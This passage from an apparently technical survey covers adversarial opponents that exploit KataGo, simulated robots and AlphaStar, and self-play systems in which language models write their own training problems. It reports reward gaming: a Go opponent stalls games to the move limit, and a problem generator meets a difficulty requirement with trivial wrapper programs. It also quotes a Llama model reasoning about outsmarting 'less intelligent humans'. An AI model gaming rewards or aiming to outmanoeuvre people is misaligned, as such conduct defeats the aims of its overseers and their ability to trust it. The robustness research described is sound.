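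The strongest version combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible score. It performed well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Without the exact calculation, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the key game. It had to estimate the best possible score on a level from the best score the mouse had ever achieved there, and a mouse rarely gets a high score by chance when there are few chests to open. The estimated regret was therefore too low in the distinguishing levels.

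The generator must also be able to find distinguishing levels. Replay cannot repeat a level that never came up, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix, although some mice still failed when the cheese was in particular places. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in these unusual levels, where designers are perhaps most likely to make mistakes.

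A minimax generator did not help. For most training mixes in the corner game, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. Mice trained with this generator performed badly everywhere, including in mazes with the cheese in the corner.

### Hidden facts and visible ones

The cheese and ice results are compatible. The mouse can see where the cheese is, so one policy is best in every maze. Extra practice on rare mazes makes the mouse more likely to learn this policy, which is still best in the common mazes. In the fruit game, apple levels and banana levels look the same until the learner has eaten, so no policy is best in both. The learner has to guess, and the best guess depends on how often each fruit is right.

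Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to hidden facts by adding a term, the irreducible regret gap. It is the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve minus the smallest average regret any policy can achieve on the real distribution. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is then guaranteed only to be within ε plus this gap of the best. For the mouse, both minimums are zero, so the gap is too.

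In the fruit game, a learner that eats the apple with probability p has an average regret of 3(1 − p) in apple levels and 10p in banana levels. The worst case is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 3/13, where both are about 2.31. On the real distribution, always eating the banana gives the lowest average regret, 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. A learner that ate the apple 3/13 of the time would earn about 2.79 in use, 0.21 less than the 3.0 available. So minimising worst-case regret lowers the average reward here even if training works perfectly.

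Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest closing the gap with a refinement like ReMiDi, which sets high-regret levels aside and then trains on others. That should help when unavoidable regret in some levels draws training away from the rest, as it did in the T-mazes. It would not change the choice of fruit, because apple and banana levels present the same situation, and ReMiDi preserves what the learner does in situations it has already covered. That choice has to be based on the real frequencies.

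Hiding the cheese would turn the helpful case into a harmful one. If a mouse can see only the tiles next to it, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 real mazes, the mouse should look in the corner first. But if a generator put the cheese somewhere else in nearly every training maze, the mouse would learn to search the corner last and would waste time in almost every real maze.

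## Opponents trained to find weaknesses in Go programs

In a two-player game, the opponent can act as the generator, because each of its moves gives the learner a new position to solve and the rules determine who wins. Most strong game programs practise against copies of themselves, so their opponent is always at their own level. Researchers have also trained separate opponents to beat a specific program. In Go, these opponents have exposed programs' mistakes that a beginner would not make.

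In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### What self-play leaves out

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. For any position, KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a search explores likely continuations. The number of positions it examines is called the number of visits, and one visit means no search.

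KataGo learns by playing itself. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves its search ranked highest, and its estimated chance of winning towards the game's actual result.

Suppose the network wrongly rates ring-shaped groups as safe. When two copies of it play each other, neither the ring's owner defends it nor the opponent attacks it, so the ring survives and the result seems to confirm the rating. If neither copy seeks the positions that would expose the error, those positions never enter training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that something like this happens and suggest that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration.

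Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent could expect to win more than half its games. Real training can stop before reaching one. If an opponent reliably beats a program, the program is not at equilibrium, and the opponent's win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable the program is.

### Robots beaten by an opponent on the ground

The method came from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of simulated robots. In one of its games, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and another humanoid tries to block it. Both had learned through self-play. The researchers then kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker for winning. Since the runner no longer changed, it was effectively part of the blocker's environment, and the blocker could learn by ordinary reinforcement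 learning.

The new blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions for the whole game and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had.

The runner fell over without being touched, apparently because of what it observed. To check this, the researchers replaced its information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the new blocker but did worse than before against the normal one. Blockers that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

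Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner. The new blocker won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner.

These robots were less capable than people, so their weaknesses might have reflected only limited skill. KataGo plays far better than any human, so it was a stronger test.

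### Training against a frozen Go program

Wang and colleagues trained their opponents as follows:

1. A new network with random weights plays a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. Training uses only the new network's moves, so it learns to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
3. When the opponent searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once the opponent wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo, and eventually to versions that search more.

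The opponent can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see the network's weights. During a game, it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The Go opponent is trained with a minimax reward. It cannot wall off the goal as the maze generator can, but it could earn the reward by becoming a better player than KataGo, which would reveal no particular weakness. The researchers therefore compared the compute used to train the opponent with the compute used to train KataGo, and tested the opponent against human amateurs.

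The amateurs served much the same purpose as the antagonist in PAIRED. If a beginner can beat the adversarial program, the problems it poses are solvable, so KataGo's losses to it reveal a blind spot.

### Winning by passing, and winning by capture

The first opponent took one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, where KataGo was far ahead. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules used in these matches, the stones stay on the board and the territory around them doesn't count, unless it is already safe from any attack. KataGo passed too early, the opponent passed in reply, and the game ended with the opponent ahead on points.

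In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it typically predicted a win by about 134 points, but it was one move from losing by about 86.

Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves. The first opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version. They then trained a new opponent against the patched program, and it found a quite different weakness.

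The opponent starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Even someone who had played for a few months might see how to save the ring.

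The table compares the two opponents against the original KataGo, without the passing rule:

| | Passing | Capturing a ring |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate without search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Win rate with search | 15% at 8 visits | 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| Training cost as a share of KataGo's | 0.13% | 14.0% |
| Against human amateurs | Loses | Loses |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at a little over 128 visits, and that 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Tseng and colleagues later put the compute used to train the ring attack at 10% of KataGo's, because they used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The ring opponent played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked at about the level of a novice.

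### Which weakness is real

The passing trick is the closer of the two to a degenerate problem. It depends on a difference between the verifier, the computer scoring rule, and what people usually mean by winning at Go. Some people argued that KataGo was just playing as a human would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional human-like features, and that it had trained under these rules more than any others. KataGo did make a mistake under those rules. But a small amount of search prevents the mistake, and practising against the trick would teach the program little beyond how to finish a game it has already won.

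The fix also left KataGo unable to pass in some positions where passing is the right choice because neither player can safely move in a shared area. It played a losing move instead. Another opponent learned to set up these positions, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

The ring is a real weakness, because capturing a large group wins under any normal rules. Other superhuman programs have it too. Without further training, the ring opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. More search helps, but KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost.

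David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network adds up liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the information returns to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. The researchers found that breaking a ring by changing one stone could greatly change KataGo's evaluation, even when the change hardly affected the real situation.

How often rings appear depends on the opponent. They are very uncommon in ordinary games, but anyone who knows the trick can produce them on purpose. Other people have since used the trick to beat several top programs.

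In principle, practising on rings also shouldn't distort ordinary play, because the whole Go board is visible. Rings are like the visible cheese in the mouse's maze rather than the hidden ice.

### Putting the attacks into training

Beginning in December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. This was enough for KataGo to defeat the original ring opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the updated KataGo, and the opponent began winning again with a slightly different ring.

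Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents against KataGo, which by December 2023 had had a year of this practice. A new ring opponent still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another opponent exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. This opponent won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much compute as KataGo's. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the two opponents' win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%, but another new ring opponent won most of its games.

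During training, the opponent that exploited the two-stone mistake learned to drag out games until they reached the move limit, when the system scored whatever was on the board. The researchers worried that it could win this way from positions it would lose if play continued. They first counted games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. When they penalized these games more heavily than any ordinary loss, the share fell to zero.

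A second defence alternated for nine rounds between training the program and training a new opponent against it. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. The program from the ninth round usually beat all the opponents from earlier rounds. Its training data still included games from every round, which probably kept it from forgetting old attacks, as can happen to the classifier in a GAN.

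The third defence was to train a Go program with a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The table shows how each defence fared against an earlier opponent and then against one trained to beat it. The visits in brackets are those of the defending program:

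| Defence | Earlier opponent's win rate | New opponent's win rate | New opponent's cost as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 0% (1,600 visits) | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| More attack positions, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) | 9% |
| Nine rounds | About 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last compute figure is high because the transformer program had a short training run and because the figure includes the compute used to train the original ring opponent. The additional training against the transformer took less compute than the transformer's own training. The transformer's defeat shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks, so self-play or deep learning in general is a more likely cause.

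### Why the patches did not spread

All nine rounds produced ring attacks, which differed in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. These are small variations to a person, and a person who can stop one can almost certainly stop them all. The programs learned to stop the versions they had practised against but remained vulnerable to others.

Patching still made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained two new opponents against the ninth program, without using any of the intermediate versions. These opponents won 81% and 91% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and both stopped improving. However, the opponent from the ninth round won 42% even at 65,536 visits, so the new opponents' failures do not show that the program was safe when it searched more.

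The retraining also made the ninth program worse at finding the best moves in ordinary positions. It lost 66% of its games against the version of KataGo from which it had started.

Over the nine rounds, training the opponents to find attacks took 5,114 processor-days, while training the defending programs to stop them took 282. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work if researchers can find varied attacks with less computation, and nine rounds are too few to rule that out.

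The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an approach that takes less computation than training an opponent. It searches directly for situations where a program does badly. Such a search may need a check that the situations can arise in play. Wang and colleagues built a Go position by hand in which Black has a simple winning plan, yet when KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the time as Black. They say the position is quite unlike a real game. A trained opponent has to reach its positions through play, so KataGo will at least enter them.

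A similar pattern appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker then found a different weakness, which accounted for most of the remaining successful attacks.

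### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained with opponents of this kind from the start. In StarCraft II, players build armies and fight in real time, and each chooses one of three races with different units. The training league had three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one for each race, were the programs that the researchers wanted to improve. They played themselves and past members of the league, and met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
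- Three main exploiters played only the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters played all past members, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The system saved copies of all these agents as they trained, and the league grew to almost 900 players in 44 days. It also occasionally reset the exploiters so they would look for new strategies.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of exploiters in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. They rated the main agents on the Elo scale, which chess also uses, and scored how well each whole league resisted exploitation:

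| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Resistance to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

A lead of 284 Elo points means winning about 84% of games, so the exploiters made the main agents much stronger as well as harder to exploit.

Every agent started from a network trained to imitate human players and lost reward for moving too far from that network's choices. Without any human data, the rating in the smaller experiment was only 149. The opponents that beat KataGo had no such penalty and started from random weights, partly to encourage exploration. An exploiter that stays close to human play is more likely to find weaknesses that people would exploit, but it may miss strategies as odd as the ring attack.

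The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main exploiters did worse as training went on, and they take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The Go experiments are a reason for caution, because several opponents in the nine rounds also did poorly, but the last one beat every version of the program, including those that had seemed secure. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker opponents had got stuck in training.

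AlphaStar's matches against people do not show whether an opponent could learn to exploit it, because it played under anonymous accounts and its opponents could not study it over repeated games. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher quoted by Garisto (2019), thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. A test closer to the KataGo one would freeze the finished AlphaStar and train a new opponent against it, without requiring that opponent to play like a human.

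## Coding problems that a language model sets itself

A language model can write its own programming problems and get the answers by running the programs, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way, without any problems or answers from people. One model with a single set of weights is both generator and learner, with a different prompt for each role.

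### Three tasks from one program

Every task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Hiding a different part gives a different kind of task:

- **Deduction:** the learner gets the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the learner gets the program and the output, and looks for an input. Any input that produces the output is correct.
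- **Induction:** the learner gets a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and writes a program that must also work on the hidden half.

The generator writes the program and the input, but Python produces the output, so the generator cannot supply a wrong answer. For induction, the generator writes new inputs and a description for an earlier program.

A task enters training only if its program runs without errors, avoids a list of banned Python modules and gives the same output twice. Two runs are a weak test, since a program that returned heads or tails at random would pass half the time. In the code printed in Zhao and colleagues' paper, both runs also happen within one Python session. An output that changes only when Python restarts, such as the order in which it lists a set of words, could still pass.

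Training began with one program that returns its input unchanged. After that, each prompt for a deduction or abduction task included six earlier tasks and an instruction to generate something different.

The main test used a seven-billion-parameter coding model from the open Qwen2.5 family. Its average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics benchmarks, although it had practised only on code. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated examples. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at three billion parameters, 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at fourteen billion. Llama-3.1-8B, from another family, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-curated mathematics problems.

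Only a small part of the gain came from rewarding the generator. In a separate test on the general-purpose seven-billion-parameter model, the full system raised the combined average from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the generator but did not train it, the average was 45.4. Leaving the earlier tasks out of the prompt lowered the average by 3.0 points, and training on deduction alone lowered it by 3.5, so the variety of tasks mattered more than the reward.

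### What the difficulty reward aims at

The generator's difficulty reward is 1 − s, where s is the learner's success rate estimated from eight attempts, or zero if every attempt fails. Because the learner may fail all eight attempts at a hard but solvable problem, the expected reward is highest at an intermediate difficulty. If the attempts are independent, this is where the learner's true success rate is about 26%.

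Let p be the learner's true chance of success and n the number of attempts. Without the rule for tasks that always fail, the reward would average 1 − p. That rule takes away a reward of 1 whenever all n attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. (When all attempts succeed, 1 − s is zero anyway.) So

expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

Writing q for 1 − p, this is q − qⁿ. Its slope, 1 − n·qⁿ⁻¹, is zero when q = n^(−1/(n−1)), so the reward is highest at

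p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1))

For eight attempts, that is about 26%.

| True success rate | Expected reward with eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The target solve rate falls as the number of attempts rises. With two attempts, the formula becomes p(1 − p), which is learnability, and the target is 50%. With 64 attempts, the target is about 6%. Adding attempts to measure the solve rate more accurately therefore also pushes the generator towards harder tasks.

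The generator gets the same reward for every valid task that the learner solves 26% of the time, whatever the task is about. Zhao and colleagues tried adding rewards for complex programs and for programs unlike earlier ones, but saw no significant difference in performance. Researchers have since tried rewards based on the learner's gradients in the same coding setup.

### Majority vote in place of execution

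The answers to most questions can't be checked by running a program, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the learner's own answers instead. It starts with two copies of a language model and trains them in turn, one to write mathematics questions and the other, the learner, to answer them. The learner answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct.

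If a is the share of answers that match the label, the generator's reward is

1 − 2·|a − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. A question enters training only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label. This gate also removes some ambiguous questions, because their answers tend to scatter.

The vote measures how often the learner's answers agree, and the most common answer may be wrong. Suppose the learner gives one wrong answer five times, the right answer three times and two other answers once each. The question earns the full reward, and the wrong answer becomes the label. Training then rewards the learner for that wrong answer and gives it nothing for the right one.

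R-Zero still raised the average of a four-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds. Training the generator helped more than it had in *Absolute Zero*. A trained generator brought the average to 48.1 after the first round, compared with 44.4 for an untrained one.

The labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues compared them with answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that 79% were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The learner from the first round, kept fixed for this test, scored 59% on the first set of questions and 47% on the third. A second check, against answers from Google's Gemini, gave lower accuracies of 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% over four rounds. In the fourth round, the benchmark average fell to 46.5.

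Wrong labels may explain only part of the decline. The smallest model in the study began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, whereas the four-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on its own output also makes it less varied and amplifies its biases.

Results were worse when one model played both roles. Its label accuracy fell from 63% in the first round to 33% in the third, and its benchmark average fell after the first round. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. *Absolute Zero* also uses one model for both roles, but the model's confidence does not affect the answer key.

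### Human examples as anchors

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined the questions that R-Zero's generator wrote. They measured variety by counting distinct two-word sequences, and the score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps of training. It later rose, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. The questions did get harder, but they were degenerate problems, because the added difficulty came mainly from padding rather than deeper reasoning.

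Their remedy, R-Few, uses human-written questions in two ways. Each prompt to the generator includes up to five of them as examples, and when it includes none, the generator invents questions freely. The learner also trains on both the human and the generated questions, with extra weight on the human ones. The generator's reward formula is the same as in R-Zero. The human questions are a random 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 from the web, or about 2,300 and 11,600 questions.

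The table gives averages over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, for models with four and eight billion parameters:

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| *Absolute Zero* | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All 232,000 human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few's questions stayed about the same length and kept their variety. With the larger model, using 5% of the human questions worked slightly better than using all of them, but with the smaller model it worked much worse. The researchers did not test the examples in the prompt separately from the examples in training, so some of R-Few's advantage over R-Zero may come from practice on good questions.

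People can also partly control what the model learns by choosing the anchors. When Yu and colleagues drew the human questions from a single subject, the learner usually improved most in that subject. Mathematics questions helped across the widest range of subjects.

### Seven combinations of reward and gate

Researchers have mostly tried to prevent collapse by improving the rewards. In May 2026, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether the reward or the gate matters more. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs, as in the deduction tasks of *Absolute Zero*, and varied three things:

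- **The generator's reward** was always 1 − s. To calculate s, the system compared the learner's answers either with the output from running the program or with the output that the generator had claimed.
- **The learner's reward** was either 1 for matching the real output, or the share of its 16 answers to the same question that agreed with the one in hand.
- **The gate** was either on, admitting only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or off, admitting anything the system could parse.

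They ran seven of the eight possible combinations, first in Python and then in a small artificial language. The models began with an accuracy of about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

| Generator scored against | Learner rewarded for | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
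| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the outcome depended on whether the gate was present. A learner trained with the gate reached 0.67 even though its reward never depended on the true answer, while even a learner rewarded for the real output fell below 0.01 without the gate. The researchers found the same split when they tested the models on finding inputs and on writing code.

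### Two routes to collapse

The first route affects learners rewarded for agreement. Say 10 of the 16 answers to a question give the same wrong output and the other 6 give the right one. Each wrong answer earns a reward of 10/16 (about 0.63) and each right answer 6/16 (about 0.38), so the update makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 agree, every answer earns the maximum reward, leaving no differences in reward to train on. In the two Python runs that collapsed this way, the gap between agreement and accuracy reached nearly 1.0, its maximum, within about 200 steps.

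Under an agreement reward, defective tasks can influence training more than clean ones because they can earn the learner more reward. Pu and colleagues found this difference in reward once the learner had settled on a false consensus.

The second route affects learners rewarded for the real output. Without a gate, the generator wrote programs whose ambiguous output depended on how Python ordered a set, how it displayed decimals or what else the program changed while running. When output varies from run to run, a sensible prediction may be marked wrong and a poor one right. Pu and colleagues conclude that the reward became uninformative. That explains why the learner stopped improving, but less clearly why it ended up far below its starting accuracy.

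The artificial language helps to separate the two routes. It has 15 operations on whole numbers, such as adding two values, comparing them or taking the larger, and each valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The language was new to the model, so what the model learned in earlier training should matter less. Learners rewarded for agreement still fell well below their starting accuracy when the gate was off, but learners rewarded for the real output stayed near theirs because the language ruled out ambiguous answers. The first route therefore comes from the training process, and the second from the kind of programs that Python allows.

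The gains in the artificial language were small. Each score comes from 150 test expressions, so a rise from 0.53 to about 0.60 could partly be chance. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be explained by chance.

### A generator that knows the right answers

In Python experiments without a gate, learners rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the generator's reward used real outputs than when it used the generator's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that access to the real outputs leads the generator to write clean, well-structured programs, and that the learner's answers converge most easily on these. Because the learner's reward doesn't depend on the real outputs, its answers can converge on wrong ones.

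The speed difference is clear in their runs, but the explanation is less certain. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards also trained on clean programs and reached 0.67, so clean programs alone cannot cause collapse. In the artificial language, the pair with the better-informed generator finished at 0.38, above the other pair's 0.18, so a generator with access to the truth does not always make the result worse.

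### How much a gate can leak

Pu and colleagues next let a fixed share of the rejected programs through, trying seven leak rates from 0% to 100%. They used the combination in which neither reward depended on real outputs.

Problems appeared in training at a much lower leak rate than in the test scores. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output-prediction test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%.

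The average score over a broader mixture of tasks hid the fact that the model could no longer do the task it was practising. At a leak rate of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%.

The researchers cite a theoretical result that, for fixed sets of problems, learning continues as long as the verifier does better than chance. A gate with a 40% leak rate still meets that condition, because it admits every valid program and rejects most invalid ones. The researchers attribute the earlier collapse to feedback, because the bad tasks that get through the gate change what the generator writes next.

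Starting with a strict gate and loosening it later did not help. The researchers allowed a 5% leak after 150 strict steps, and accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. The same leak caused a much smaller loss when it was present from the start, so results may vary much from run to run.

The strict gate gave the best scores, but it did not sustain the supply of new problems. The learner improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it replayed stored tasks, and stopped improving after about 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals were entering the training pool. Admitting faulty programs did not solve this shortage, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

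### Checking solutions by proof

When a learner predicts a program's output, a computer can check the prediction against the one correct answer. Writing a program is harder to check, because unit tests try only some inputs and a wrong program can pass them all. *Propose, Solve, Verify* replaces the tests with formal verification. The generator writes a specification, which states precisely which inputs the program must accept and what must be true of its output. The learner writes the program in Rust, along with any steps the proof needs. A tool called Verus accepts the program only if it can prove that the program meets the specification for every allowed input.

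Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it cannot complete the proof. The researchers therefore trained the learner to imitate accepted solutions and did not penalise it for rejected ones.

The generator in this system is given a prompt with 12 earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the learner's latest results, and an instruction to write a new one at a chosen level. It is not trained with a reward, and the prompt controls difficulty only loosely. The learner's average success rate was 55% on problems meant to be easy, 45% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones, with a wide spread in each group.

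Training started from 274 specifications. The table shows how often a three-billion-parameter learner then solved unfamiliar problems from two other collections, MBPP and HumanEval, in a single attempt:

| Training | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting problems only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Full system | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Without checking solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Without difficulty labels | 23.0% | 13.8% |
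| With the same examples in every prompt | 20.3% | 14.3% |

Without the check on solutions, generated problems barely helped on one collection and hurt performance on the other. The difficulty labels mattered much less than the check. Spreading the work over more rounds also helped. With 1,000 generated specifications, the learner's success rate on the problems that training started from was 21.0% when it trained in one round and 42.3% when it trained in five.

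A separate gate checked that each specification was valid, and more than half of the distinct specifications failed. Removing this gate roughly doubled the computation needed for attempting problems but did not lower the learner's scores. An invalid specification has no verifiable solution, so the check on solutions kept these problems out of training anyway. The learners in the gate experiment trained on every answer to an admitted task, so they did not have this protection.

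### Practice for a single hard problem

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) applied the same loop to one target problem at a time. The model has no similar problems to practise on and no way to check its answer to the target, so it writes easier problems of its own. One target was to find the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes a given number. The practice problems included counting how many numbers in a list each divisor divides, and finding the largest whole number that divides at least K of them.

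The generator first writes a program that solves the new problem. It then writes the problem statement and the test inputs to fit that program, and running the program gives the correct outputs. This order makes it less likely that the statement, tests and solution contradict one another.

Several checks keep the practice problems healthy:

- A gate rejects a problem if its program crashes or runs too long, if its tests are all duplicates, or if its output never changes. The gate in *Absolute Zero* has no such rule against constant outputs.
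- The generator pays a fixed penalty for each rejected problem. For the others, it earns most when the learner succeeds half the time.
- The system updates a stored problem's solve rate whenever the learner tries it again, and reuses only problems with a rate between 10% and 80%.

Yoshiyama and colleagues also advise checking during training whether the generator is drifting towards problems that earn reward but no longer help with the target, and whether the learner's answers are becoming less varied. They trained the generator and learner as separate sets of adjustments to one frozen model, because a single set for both roles gave conflicting updates.

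Self-play raised an eight-billion-parameter model's share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points, with no way to check answers to the target problems. These were competitive programming problems that the model sometimes solved, but in fewer than 70% of attempts. Most of the improvement came within ten training steps. The gain was close to zero on problems that the model had solved in at most 10% of attempts. When the right answer was already the model's most common one, taking a majority vote worked slightly better than self-play.

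### What a gate cannot check

Running a program can show that a task has a definite answer, but not that the task is worth practising. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked the generator for programs that built on earlier ones, so that the tasks would become steadily harder. The generator often wrote a program that just called the earlier one and returned its result unchanged. The new task was valid and included the earlier program as required, but it was no harder. A rule could reject that trick, but the generator might find another.

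It is also hard to predict which features make a task useless. Some programs in *Absolute Zero* contained variables that gave away the answer, and others had comments explaining what the code did. Removing either the variables or the comments lowered performance, so a stricter filter that rejected these programs would have removed helpful tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the comments made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable, and that the learner still had to reason even when the program gave away the answer.

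The gate may not check whether a problem's written statement describes the program. The gate in *Test-Time Self-Play* runs the program and examines its outputs, but does not compare them with the text. Formal verification has a similar limit because it checks the solution against the specification rather than the intended task. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Systems that invent theorems have the same difficulty because a strict proof checker also accepts useless problems.

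Checking programs also does not detect problems in the reasoning behind them. While training a Llama model, Zhao and colleagues found a passage of reasoning in which the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call for human oversight and further work on safety.

Finally, a gate that checks tasks one at a time cannot detect a poor mixture of tasks, and it may make the mixture less realistic. *Absolute Zero* bans modules for dates, random numbers and logging, all of which are common in everyday software. The bans make answers easier to check and programs safer to run, but the learner gets no practice with those modules.

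## Theorems invented to train a theorem prover

In formal mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, so a learner almost never earns reward for a wrong answer. Several teams have used this to train models that invent theorems and practise proving them. An invented theorem is a conjecture until someone proves it, and papers often call the generator a conjecturer and the learner a prover. The proofs stay valid, but in long training runs the conjectures can become so cluttered that proving them teaches the learner little.

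### How Lean checks a proof

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A theorem in Lean has premises and a conclusion, both precise enough for a computer to process. A proof is usually a list of commands called tactics. The tactics assemble a data structure containing the whole argument, and a core program called the kernel checks that this structure is valid (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A Lean proof covers every case of the statement. The check also doesn't depend on how often the learner repeats an answer, so a false consensus like those in R-Zero earns no reward.

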